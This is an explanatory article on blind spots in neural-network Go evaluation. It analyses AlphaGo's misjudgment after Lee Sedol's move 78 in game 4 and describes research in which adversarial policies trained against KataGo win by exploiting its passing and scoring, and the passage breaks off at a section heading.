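# Blind spots in learned Go evaluation, from AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol to the attacks on KataGo

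## How does a Go program judge a position?

Go is a two-player board game in which each side tries to surround more of the board than the other. For decades computers played it at amateur level, largely because nobody could write a good rule for telling who is ahead in the middle of a game. Programs became much stronger when they learned to judge positions with neural networks. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and later programs play far above any human. Yet these programs misjudge some kinds of position badly, and with near certainty. AlphaGo lost a game to the Korean professional Lee Sedol in 2016 after a misjudgment of this sort. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that lose to human amateurs but won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, then the strongest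 publicly available program, at settings where it is stronger than any person.

### The rules

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and an empty point next to a group is a liberty. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

An eye is an empty point that a group completely encloses. The opponent normally cannot play there, because the new stone would have no liberties. If the eye is the group's last liberty, however, the opponent can play there and capture the group. The opponent can therefore kill a group with one eye by filling every outside liberty and then playing inside. A group with two eyes is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Programs use a strict version of this idea, in which a group is "pass-alive"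 if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. An algorithm that David Benson published in 1976 can prove this for a given board.

Many groups are neither clearly alive nor clearly dead. When neither of two neighbouring groups of opposite colours has two eyes, they are in a capturing race, and in simple cases counting liberties shows who will win. If each group has four liberties, the player who moves first wins, but if one has five and the other four, the group with five wins whoever moves first.

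When a player captures a single stone, the opponent can sometimes capture the capturing stone immediately, and the two could go on taking back and forth forever. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so a player who wants the stone back must first play elsewhere, usually with a threat that the opponent needs to answer. Because longer loops can also arise, most rule sets include a superko rule. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes two forms of this rule. Positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier board, while situational superko forbids such a move only when the same player would be next to move as before.

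The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under area scoring, each side gets one point for every intersection its stones occupy or surround, and White, who moves second, receives compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo's rules don't include this agreement. They score the board as it stands, except that the version used in most of the experiments first removes stones stranded inside pass-alive groups.

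Under area scoring, whether a large group lives or dies can decide the game. If a group of 40 stones dies, its owner loses 40 points and the opponent gains 40, a swing of 80 points. Games between strong players are often decided by only a few points, so a program that misjudges one large group can get the winner wrong even if it evaluates the rest of the board perfectly.

### The policy network and the value network

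A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can play out every line. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the two kinds of network AlphaGo uses to reduce the search. The policy network takes in the board and gives each legal move a probability of being the right move, which narrows the choice. The value network takes in the same board and returns one number, an estimate of which player will win, so the program can judge a position without playing the game to its end.

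DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on the KGS Go server. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. DeepMind had this copy play 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict who had won.

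The team took only one position per game to keep the value network from memorising its training positions. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, and a network trained on complete human games memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. With one position per self-play game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

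Silver and colleagues describe the value network's output as a double approximation, v_θ(s) ≈ v^p(s) ≈ v\*(s). The network's output for position s is v_θ(s), the average result if the policy p plays both sides from there is v^p(s), and the result under perfect play is v\*(s). Either approximation can fail separately. The network may predict the results of the policy's games against itself badly, or it may predict them well in a position where the policy would miss the decisive move.

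Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo from random moves through self-play alone, without any human games, and released the code and trained networks publicly. KataGo's single network has two main outputs, or "heads", which do the work of AlphaGo's policy and value networks and usually go by the same names. During self-play, the program searches before each move. Training pushes the policy network towards the moves the search favoured, and the value network towards the final result of the game. Wu also added other training targets, such as which player ends up owning each point, and a few hand-written inputs, such as whether a stone has one, two or three liberties.

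The value network's training penalty is proportional to −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the eventual winner. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. The penalty for confident errors is therefore large, but it applies only to positions that appear in the training games.

KataGo's main run of 2019 took 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 chips and produced 4.2 million games. Wang and colleagues put that at 513 GPU-days, or days of computing on one V100, and estimate that the 2022 network they attacked took at least 15,881 to train. Volunteers have continued the training since November 2020 and have produced over 106 million games, according to KataGo's training site. In late August 2026 the project began moving self-play to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and its strongest confidently rated network is now a transformer. Most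 of the published attacks date from before the switch and target convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small overlapping patches.

### The search

Neither program simply plays the policy network's favourite move. Both run a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one line at a time. Each line starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At every position on the way, the search takes the move with the largest

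Q + c·P·√N/(1+n)

where Q is the average value that the search has found so far beneath that move, for the player whose turn it is; P is the probability that the policy network gives the move; N is the number of times the search has already tried any move from this position; n is the number of times it has tried this particular one; and c is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets (Wu used 1.1). The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has so far neglected, and it shrinks as n grows.

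When a line reaches a position new to the tree, the program evaluates it and adds the result to the running average of every move along the path. Then it starts the next line. The number of lines it searches before playing a move is called its visits. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it visited most often. This method is less sensitive to a few outlying evaluations than picking the move with the highest average. KataGo also chooses based on visit counts.

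In 2016, AlphaGo scored the new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a quick game played from there to the end by a much cruder policy. That policy picked a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, but matched human moves only 24% of the time. Rollouts alone evaluated positions poorly, but the equal mixture won at least 95% of games against the other variants that DeepMind tried, and Silver and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other. KataGo doesn't use rollouts. It relies entirely on its network, except when a line of play reaches the end of the game and the rules determine the result.

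The formula also shows how a good move can go unexamined. For a move it has not yet tried, KataGo sets Q to the average value of the current position minus a deduction of up to 0.2. Suppose the favourite move is worth about that average, and the policy network gives some other move a probability of one in 1,000. With Wu's constants, that move must make up the 0.2 through its bonus, 1.1 × 0.001 × √N, which takes roughly 33,000 visits. At one in 10,000 it takes about 3.3 million. Even then, the search tries the move only once before returning to other moves if the value network rates the resulting position poorly. Wu saw a version of this problem in training, where the first evaluation of a good but unexpected move could be so poor that the search never returned to it. He therefore forced a minimum number of visits on such moves during self-play.

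### Visits and playing strength

More visits make a program stronger, with diminishing returns. Players and programs are usually compared on the Elo scale, where a 230-point gap predicts that the higher-rated side will win about 79% of games. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's rating rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of its visits. According to its training site, each doubling of speed adds somewhere around 150 to 250 points.

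To compare KataGo with human players, Wang and colleagues started with ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and linked it to KataGo through matches between programs. They estimate that the 2022 network with no search plays like a weak professional, at about 2,740 points. With eight visits it ranks in the world's top 500. Beyond 128 visits it passes the best humans, and at 512 it is near 4,500, when the top-ranked player was at 3,845. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for the late 2023 network lower, at 64 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, and at that pace 128 visits would take about a twentieth of a second.

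These estimates are extrapolations that assume strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. There were reasonable grounds for this assumption. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go become more transitive as the players get better. A program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs is a clear exception, but the estimates are still usable as measures of KataGo's strength against opponents who are trying to play good Go.

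### Average case and worst case

A system's average-case performance is how well it does against ordinary opponents. This can be much better than its worst-case performance, which is how well it does against the opponent that suits it least.

Suppose an evaluator misjudges one position in 10,000 and loses every game in which it meets such a position. Over 150 moves, against an opponent who doesn't know where the errors are, it has a 1 − 0.9999^150, or about 1.5%, chance of meeting at least one. Its win rate therefore drops by at most 1.5 percentage points, which a few hundred test games would probably not reveal. But an opponent who can steer the game into one of those positions wins every time.

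Search protects well against errors scattered at random. If one evaluation in 10,000 is bad, a search of 1,000 visits will usually include none, and a single one would hardly change the average. Search helps much less when the errors cluster, as they do in a blind spot, which is a recognisable class of positions that an evaluator misjudges badly although it is accurate on ordinary ones. If the board contains a group that the value network wrongly takes to be safe, nearly every position in the search tree may contain that group too, and the search then averages evaluations that nearly all share the same mistake.

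Positions unlike those in the training data are called out of distribution, and they are the natural place to look for blind spots. The two terms differ, however, because a network may judge an out-of-distribution position correctly and may keep misjudging a kind of position that its training data contains.

Game theorists measure a strategy's worst case by its exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent can win against it, on average, than that opponent would win if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, perfect play gives each side an average of 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because the opponent can always play paper. Choosing among the three moves at random, with equal probability, has an exploitability of 0.

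Idealised self-play would find that second strategy. If in each round the player learns the best reply to the average of all its earlier play, its overall mixture approaches a third each of rock, paper and scissors. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that procedures of this sort converge to a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, nobody can exploit a Nash equilibrium strategy. But if the player learns only the best reply to its latest version, it cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each version beats the previous one but is just as exploitable.

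Real training falls well short of the ideal. In Wu's run, the current network played both sides, the training data came from a moving window of recent games, and a new network took over once it won at least 100 of 200 games against the old one. A weakness that both networks share puts neither at a disadvantage in such a match. If the network rates a doomed group as safe and gives the capturing moves almost no probability, the capture seldom happens in self-play, so training seldom corrects the value network's error. Wu added random noise to the choice of moves to find unexpected ones, but a plan that needs several unlikely moves in a row will rarely appear by chance. Tseng and colleagues offer a similar likely explanation, that playing only an opponent identical in strength and reasoning discourages exploration, but they have not tested it directly.

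Exploitability is a coarse measure in Go. Half-point komi rules out draws and the game involves no luck, so against a program that always answers a given position the same way, the best possible opponent playing a given colour wins either every game or none. Perfect play is out of reach on a board with about 10^172 possible positions, and Wang and colleagues assume that KataGo has weaknesses. They expected self-play to have found the easy ones already, and set out to learn how much computation it takes to find one of the others and whether the player that finds it is good at Go.

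## What did AlphaGo get wrong after Lee Sedol's move 78?

In March 2016, six years before researchers trained programs to attack KataGo, Lee Sedol exposed a serious error in AlphaGo's judgment in an ordinary match. Lee, who had won 18 international titles, played five games against AlphaGo in Seoul. Each side had two hours per game, then three 60-second overtime periods. AlphaGo won the first three games. Lee won the fourth, on 13 March, after AlphaGo misplayed a position in which it had seemed comfortably ahead.

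### Game 4

Lee played White. He took territory along the edges and in the corners and let AlphaGo build up influence across the top and centre, which he then had to invade. Michael Redmond, a professional who commentated on the match, told Chris Garlock of the American Go E-Journal that Lee had been trying this plan since game 2. For a long time the plan seemed to be failing again. In his match log, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis describes AlphaGo's position in the first half of the game as strong. By move 77, commentators had begun to treat Lee's game as lost.

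At move 78 Lee placed a stone at L11, wedged between two black stones. This is the centre of the board just before he played it, with Black as ● and White as ○:

```
     J K L M N O
 14  . . . ● ○ ○
 13  . ○ . . ● ○
 12  . . . ● ● ○
 11  . ● a ● ○ ●
 10  . b c . ○ ●
  9  ○ . ● . ○ .
```

Lee played at *a*. AlphaGo answered at *b* (K10), though some players later argued for *c* (L10). Lee continued at M10, AlphaGo played L12, and Lee's next move, K12, also impressed the commentators. AlphaGo captured the wedge stone at move 91, but by then Lee's other stones in the centre were breaking out, and analysts put him in the lead by move 92. AlphaGo played a series of very poor moves between moves 87 and 101. It resigned after move 180.

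Hassabis said on Twitter that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when the value network's output was around 70%, and that the output "dived" at move 87, as Domonoske reported for NPR in *After 3 Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer*.

A player with a 70% chance of winning should still lose three games in ten, so the loss alone doesn't show that AlphaGo's 70% estimate was wrong. That estimate was also well below the near-certainty of winning that KataGo predicts in some lost positions. By Hassabis's account, the network's estimate stayed high for about eight moves after the mistake, which is better evidence of a misjudgment.

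### The move AlphaGo did not expect

AlphaGo failed to anticipate the wedge and then answered it badly. These are separate failures, though popular accounts of the game often use the first to explain the second.

In its post-match statement, reproduced on History of Information, DeepMind put the chance of someone playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000. DeepMind didn't give a source for the figure there, but it probably came from a policy network trained to predict human moves.

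The selection formula shows what such a low probability does to a search. AlphaGo's match settings are not public, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Let c be 5, let values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and suppose that the search has visited the position before move 78 10,000 times. The untried wedge then has a bonus of

5 × 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.05

If the search initially values the wedge more than 0.05 below White's favourite move, it won't have tried the wedge even once.

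AlphaGo's actual searches were probably much larger. DeepMind gave its speed in 2016 as 60,000 positions a second, or 3.6 million a minute. If half of those visits went through the position before move 78, the bonus for the untried wedge would be about 0.67, enough for the search to try it. But the bonus shrinks with every try. If the wedge looked 0.1 worse than the move the search preferred for White, the search would abandon it after about six tries out of 1.8 million, which is very few for exploring a long fight with several plausible moves at each turn.

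The low probability AlphaGo gave the wedge at move 78 can therefore explain why its move 77 allowed it. That probability can't directly explain move 79, because the wedge was already on the board in every line AlphaGo searched by then.

AlphaGo's failure to expect move 78 may have indirectly affected its reply. A program can keep the part of its search tree that follows from the opponent's actual move, but if it hardly examined that move, it has little earlier analysis to reuse. A player called Uberdude suggested this in a forum discussion with Solomon, an amateur 5-dan. Timings from the same discussion show that AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79, so it didn't make up for the missing analysis by thinking longer.

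### Whether the wedge worked

Professionals admired move 78 immediately. Gu Li, a leading Chinese player, called it a "divine move", and Redmond called it brilliant. Their praise doesn't show whether the move works against the best reply.

On the day of the game, apetresc (2016), in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, asked what White could achieve if Black answered at L10, which leaves the wedge stone with one liberty. Apetresc suspected that White could get at most a ko for the life of the centre group, and would probably lose it because Black had many threats nearby. Solomon also judged L10 stronger than K10 but still considered the wedge Lee's best move, which is possible if Lee's position was so bad that even his best move should have failed.

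The reply at L10 was easy to miss. Another contributor to the thread reported that the professional An Younggil said he hadn't seen it while watching the game. Solomon checked the parts of the live commentaries where Gu Li and the Chinese champion Ke Jie discussed the wedge, and found that neither covered L10.

Later engine analysis seems to support the doubters. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), the game-analysis service AI Sensei reported that its version of KataGo would "remain calm and keep a comfortable lead" after the wedge. The note is brief, comes from a company that sells engine analysis, and gives no win rate, number of visits or sequence of moves. KataGo also misjudges some fights, so its verdict isn't proof. But it matches the conclusion of the players who analysed L10 by hand, so the wedge would probably have failed against the best reply.

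If so, the value network may have been right to favour Black before AlphaGo replied. Its error would then be that it continued to favour Black after K10, although that move had given away much or all of the advantage. It is hard to say how large the error was, because An Younggil named Black's move 105 as the final losing move, which implies that AlphaGo still had chances long after move 79.

### Why the reply was wrong

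AlphaGo chose K10 using its value network, rollouts and search. An error in one could have affected the choice only if the others failed to correct it.

The evidence against the value network is the most direct, because Hassabis was reporting its output. If the network had evaluated the position after K10 correctly, the search would have received a poor evaluation almost as soon as it tried the move.

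AlphaGo's rollouts were badly suited to correcting the error. Their crude policy matched human moves about 30% of the time, according to Aja Huang, a main developer of AlphaGo, who later corrected the 24% figure in DeepMind's 2016 paper. If a rollout had to find eight particular moves in a row to show that White's stones escape, and had a 30% chance of finding each one, about one rollout in 15,000 would succeed. This is only a rough guide because the real fight allowed some alternatives, but quick random play is generally poor at fights that depend on an exact order of moves.

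The order of White's moves may have mattered here. On one reading of the position, White's threats in the centre failed alone and in small combinations, but worked all together. Six threats, for example, can be played in 720 different orders. If most of White's attempts failed, a search would be unlikely to explore the one combination that succeeded.

David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, blamed a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which neglects moves that look unpromising and can therefore miss a single important line. Neglecting the wedge itself could explain only move 77, which AlphaGo played before it. The same weakness could explain move 79 if White's best play after K10 included another move that the policy network considered unlikely. Lee's K12 may be such a move, but DeepMind's post-match statement doesn't include a probability for K12.

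More time at move 79 probably wouldn't have helped AlphaGo much. Another contributor to Solomon's thread, yoyoma, argued this on the grounds that the value network's estimate fell late. AlphaGo searched again before moves 81, 83 and 85, each time from a position closer to the outcome, and the estimate still hadn't dropped. It spent longer on move 87. This looks more like the network misjudging many related positions than like one unlucky search.

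Whether to blame the value network or the shallow search is partly a matter of description. A good enough network would have made deep search unnecessary, and a deep enough search would have reached positions that the network could judge. In the game, it took about eight more moves to reach such positions.

### The poor moves after move 87

After the estimate fell, AlphaGo's network rated its position as bad, as the human experts did, but the program played moves that made the position worse. Apetresc complained that it threw away all its "aji", the Go term for possibilities that a player can exploit later. A strong human who is behind usually preserves these, keeps the game complicated and waits for a mistake.

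AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, so it treated a 30-point loss the same as a one-point loss. 9to5Google quoted Mile Gu, an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University, after the game. He argued that this explained the strange moves, because when every sensible move has a low chance of winning, the program plays moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent answers at exactly the right point.

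The averaging in the search can make such moves look attractive. Suppose a solid move wins 15% of the time, while a trick move wins unless White finds the one correct answer among 20 replies. A search that has tried each reply once gives the trick a value of 95%. As the search concentrates on the correct answer, the average falls towards zero. If time runs out before the average drops below 15%, the program plays the trick.

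Gu's explanation works best where the correct reply is hard to find, so it fits move 97 less well. AlphaGo put a stone at C4, between two white stones in Lee's corner, and Lee played on the point above it, leaving it with one liberty. Any decent policy network should give that reply a high probability. The horizon effect, in which a program plays forcing moves that push a bad outcome beyond the reach of its search, may explain such moves better. Ormerod regarded moves 87 to 101 as typical of programs that use Monte Carlo search.

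AlphaGo played some good tactics between moves 131 and 141 but didn't recover. DeepMind had set it to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%. If that rule applied throughout, its overall estimate stayed above 20% until near the end, more than 70 moves after the move An Younggil considered decisive. AlphaGo may therefore still have overestimated its chances even after its estimate dropped.

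### What DeepMind said it repaired

At the press conference, Hassabis said that Lee's brilliant play had pressured AlphaGo into mistakes, according to the Korean start-up news site beSUCCESS. Domonoske reported that the team also acknowledged its programmers weren't good enough at Go to test the program's weaknesses, so they needed a player like Lee to find them.

Huang discussed the game again on 29 June 2016, in a lecture at a computer-games conference in Leiden. In the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, wineandgolover passed on the news that AlphaGo now answered move 78 correctly. Yoyoma then watched the recording and posted notes in the thread, describing a slide that listed two explanations, both with question marks. One was a horizon effect, with the answer too deep in the search tree. The other was a weakness in the value network, caused by too few similar positions in its training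 data. Yoyoma understood that the fix was mostly further training.

These notes are second-hand. Leiden University's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) confirms that the lecture took place but doesn't mention game 4. If the notes are accurate, the team had fixed AlphaGo's reply without determining why it was wrong. The notes include an audience member's question about how many more such weaknesses AlphaGo had, but no answer.

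The notes also describe a graph showing the version that played Lee as three to four handicap stones stronger than the one that beat Fan Hui. That is an enormous gain at this level, but it didn't prevent the error in game 4.

DeepMind had seen such errors before the match. David Silver, who led the project, later recalled that in about one game in five AlphaGo developed what the team called a "delusion", a gap in its knowledge that persisted for tens of moves, so he predicted that AlphaGo would win the match 4–1. If each game had an independent one-in-five chance of a delusion, five games would have a 41% chance of containing exactly one and a 33% chance of containing none. The loss was therefore close to what the team could have expected from its own tests, though it surprised many spectators.

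Silver described the later fix in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, an interview in Communications of the ACM. The team had collected 100 positions that had produced delusions. AlphaZero, a successor that learned from self-play without human games, judged all 100 correctly by the end of its training. When the team repeated the training from new random weights, AlphaZero corrected the delusions in roughly the same order. Silver concluded that a system needs no special training to correct such errors if it has enough opportunity to learn by trial and error.

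A perfect score on 100 known positions is good evidence that the program had learned to handle them, but weaker evidence about delusions in general, because the team could only collect the ones it had noticed. Silver also does not say whether the position from game 4 was in the set.

Match results also show that delusions had become rare in games against people trying to play well. Silver recalled that the next version of AlphaGo won all 60 of its games against strong human players. If delusions had still made it lose one game in five, the chance of that result would have been less than two in a million. However, these opponents couldn't search thousands of games for a weakness and then exploit it repeatedly.

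Silver accepted that correcting one error can create another. He was optimistic because of a theorem that continued self-improvement would lead a program to perfect play if it could store a separate value for every position. No computer could store that many values for Go, and a neural network has to judge nearly every position by its resemblance to others.

Delusions are also hard to recognise from outside. In game 5 AlphaGo let a group of its stones die in what looked like another blunder. Silver recalled that the team was convinced it was misjudging the position again, but AlphaGo won. DeepMind published analyses of all five games that September (American Go E-Journal, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, 2016). For the last of these, *Game 5* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016), Fan Hui studied the program's data and found that its estimated chance of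 winning had barely changed when the group died. The estimate was above 70% ten moves later and reached 92% by move 144. AlphaGo's estimate had also been steady and high after move 79 of game 4, when it was wrong, and the experts in the room couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart.

### Was the position out of distribution?

Huang's suggestion that the training data held too few similar positions, in other words that the position was out of distribution, is plausible. The original value network learned from 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. Nobody outside DeepMind knows how often comparable fights arose in those games, but suppose that one arose in every 100,000 games and that its critical phase lasted eight moves out of 150. The training set would then contain about 16 positions from such phases, which is very few for learning a fight that depends on exact tactics.

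The 1-in-10,000 figure is weaker support than it appears, because it measures how unlikely one move was, while the value network judges positions. Players also make such unlikely moves regularly, since most legal moves in a position are unlikely. If 200 of them each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, a human will play one of the 200 on 2% of turns, or about three times in a game of 150 moves. DeepMind's statement in History of Information gives the same odds for AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2, which AlphaGo won.

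The position in game 4 might instead have been familiar enough but difficult. If AlphaGo's policy usually missed White's way out of the centre, Black would win most of AlphaGo's games against itself, and 70% could be an accurate prediction of those results. The network would then have fitted its training results correctly, but the games behind them would have been misplayed. Training on more positions of the same kind, with results from the same policy, wouldn't have corrected it. Some professionals also overlooked L10, which shows that this part of the board was hard for strong human players too.

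The success of further training doesn't show which explanation is right, because more self-play would have both supplied new positions and strengthened the policy that determined their results. DeepMind could have tested the two effects separately by first adding positions from similar fights without changing the policy, then replaying those positions with a stronger policy. It published no such test and never released the program, so outsiders couldn't run one.

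It is also unclear whether game 4 revealed a blind spot, meaning a recognisable class of positions. Lee won one game with one sequence, and he lost game 5 after returning to a similar territorial strategy. Silver's 100 positions show that AlphaGo had many delusions, but he described no pattern that would let a player produce one on purpose.

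## How can a weak player be trained to beat a superhuman program?

A program can learn to exploit an opponent's weaknesses by playing it tens of thousands of times, whereas Lee Sedol had only five games against AlphaGo. Wang and colleagues used this approach to attack KataGo. Their first adversary trained for about 92,000 games and won nearly every game against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting it to pass too early. After the team stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same method produced a second adversary, which captures large groups of stones and beats KataGo at superhuman settings.

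### What the attacker can do

The adversary plays under the same rules as KataGo, placing a stone or passing on each turn. Most earlier attacks on game-playing networks altered the network's input, and one attack on Go programs inserted extra moves into the game. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can choose the opponent's moves could win more easily by making the opponent resign.

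Besides playing games against the victim, the attacker has "gray-box" access to its network. It can submit any position and read the output, but it has no access to the weights, the millions of numbers set during training. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. KataGo's weights are public, so a real attacker could use more information than the team allowed itself.

The victim's network also stays fixed while the adversary trains, as it would in a program that a company trains once and then sells. A human professional who lost to the same trick twice would start to watch for it, but the victim doesn't learn from its defeats, so the adversary can practise one trick indefinitely.

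### Two earlier attacks

The setting comes from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), which trained adversaries for two-player games between simulated robots, including a soccer penalty shootout. The victims had learned through self-play against older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. They were well below human level, and according to Wang and colleagues the adversary could often win just by causing small changes in the victim's movements. A Go player can't affect its opponent's movements, so it has to get the opponent to choose a losing move.

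Timbers, Bard and colleagues applied a similar idea to Go in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). Once one player's strategy is fixed, the game becomes a single-player problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best reply. The reply it finds may not be the best possible, so its win rate gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is.

Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value network had learned. With 800 visits per move for the victim, the attacker won roughly 20% of games against one version and 40% against the other. The version that lost more often to the attacker won about 77% of the games between the two. It appeared to be better in the average case but worse in the worst case, though the comparison is uncertain because both of the attacker's win rates are lower bounds on what a better attacker could achieve.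 When Timbers and colleagues trained the attacker on a victim with one visit and then gradually raised the number to 800, they obtained results of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read those results as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits.

It is uncertain whether that victim was superhuman, because the program is proprietary and has no recorded games against people or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength at 800 visits through three chains of comparisons with other players, with results ranging from about 300th in the world to slightly better than Lee Sedol. They chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

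### Training against the victim

The adversary trains much as KataGo did, except that it learns from games against the victim instead of games against itself. Wang and colleagues call this "victim-play".

The adversary always plays against the victim, so its value network learns the probability of beating the victim from a given position. It can therefore assign a high value to a position that any competent opponent would win, if the victim reliably misplays it.

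The adversary trains only on positions from its own turns. The game records also contain KataGo's moves, but learning from them would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo instead of exploiting it.

The adversary's network starts from random weights because the threat model rules out copying the victim's. A random start also makes training more likely to find a weakness instead of producing a slightly stronger KataGo. The network is small, with six blocks of layers compared with 40 in the strongest victim, and it needs about one forty-eighth as much arithmetic to evaluate a position.

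An adversary trained from a random start loses almost every game at first. If every game is a loss, the results don't show which moves were better. KataGo's additional training targets, such as which player ends up owning each point, help because the adversary can learn them even from games it loses.

The other remedy is a curriculum, in which the adversary faces weak versions of the victim before strong ones. KataGo's developers have published checkpoints, or saved copies of the network, from throughout its training. The first adversary began by playing a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through, and moved to a later one each time its win rate passed 50%. The sixth and last checkpoint, which the team called Latest, was the strongest confidently rated network at the time. None of the six used search.

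The team first trained the second adversary against a much earlier checkpoint, whose network was as small as the adversary's own. After ten more checkpoints without search, the team fixed the victim's network at Latest and raised its visits in steps from 2 to 131,072. The adversary had to win 75% of games against each searching victim before moving to the next. The compute needed for a training game grows in proportion to the victim's visits, so the last steps took by far the most compute per game.

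### A search that uses the victim's moves

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search models the opponent as choosing moves much as the program itself would. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is the same program. It would be a serious mistake for the adversary, because its own network predicts KataGo's moves poorly.

Wang and colleagues changed how the adversary's search handles the victim's turns. The search still picks the adversary's moves with KataGo's selection formula. When a simulated line reaches a position where the victim is to move, the search draws a move at random from the probabilities given by the victim's policy network. It averages only the results of finished games and the value estimates for positions where the adversary is to move. The adversary's value network has never trained on positions where the victim is to move, which is probably why the search leaves them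 out.

Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins unless the victim finds one reply, and the victim's policy network gives that reply a 2% probability. An ordinary search that rates the reply as good will concentrate on it, so the trap's estimated value will fall towards zero. The modified search follows the reply in only about 2% of its lines, so the estimated value stays near 98%. The adversary will therefore set the trap even if a human beginner would see the correct reply at once.

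This sampling version of the search almost perfectly models a victim that plays without search. When KataGo chooses a move, it averages its network's output over rotated and reflected copies of the board, which this version does not do. A second version copies the averaging, which takes up to eight times as much computation to simulate the victim, but it performed no better in tests with the second adversary.

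A more serious problem arises when the real victim searches, because its search may find a reply that its policy network nearly ruled out. To avoid this, the recursive version runs a complete search for the victim at every simulated victim turn. With the victim's own settings, this models the victim perfectly except for the randomness in its search. But it also multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. If the adversary uses 600 visits and the victim 4,096, one move by the adversary takes roughly 2.5 million simulated visits. The team therefore trained its adversaries with the sampling version.

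A rough simulation of the victim's search can still be useful. The second adversary lost nine of 50 games against a victim with a million visits, and a Go expert on the team found that it had thrown away a winning position in five of those losses. The team replayed those five positions with the recursive search. Simulating the victim with 10 visits corrected the adversary's move in two positions, 100 visits corrected three, and 100,000 corrected all five. Five positions are too few to estimate how much the win rate would rise, but they indicate that some of the adversary's losses came from underestimating its opponent.

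### The passing attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 V100 GPU-days, or about 12 days on the single newer card the team used as its reference. That is 0.13% of the computation used to train Latest.

In a typical game, the adversary secures one corner of the board and scatters stones over much of the rest. The victim surrounds most of the board, including those stones, and then passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game.

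The rules then score the board as it stands. An area of connected empty points belongs to a player only if no opposing stone touches it. One hopeless black stone inside a white area of 100 empty points can make all 100 count for nobody. The exception for stones stranded inside pass-alive groups doesn't help the victim, because it passes before its groups meet that strict standard. The adversary's corner contains no opposing stones, so it counts in full.

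The team examined 250 of these games. The victim passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5%. It predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but was one move from losing by an average of 86.

The adversary's much smaller network judged the same games accurately. Shortly before the end, its root-mean-square error in predicting the score was under two points, compared with about 223 for the victim. Neural networks can therefore learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the victim failed because the adversary's games were out of distribution, meaning that they looked very different from the self-play games it had learned from.

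The team also tried some very simple attacks, including one that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can. Against Latest without search, this edge attack won 45% of its games as White but almost none as Black, because its wins usually depended on White's 6.5-point komi. The trained adversary wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points, so it had learned a more effective strategy than random play near the edge. An older KataGo checkpoint without search lost every game to both the edge attack and an attack that played random moves anywhere on the board.

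A small amount of search stops these attacks. The simple attacks did badly once the victim had four visits. At eight visits, the trained adversary's win rate fell to 15% with the sampling search but was 88% with the recursive search. At 16 visits, even the recursive search won only 8% of games, and at 32 the attack no longer worked. This is probably because a search that tries a pass and then a pass in reply reaches the end of the game, where the result comes from the rules instead of the value network.

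The passing attack therefore never beat KataGo at superhuman strength, which by the team's estimate takes more than 128 visits.

### Was it only a scoring technicality?

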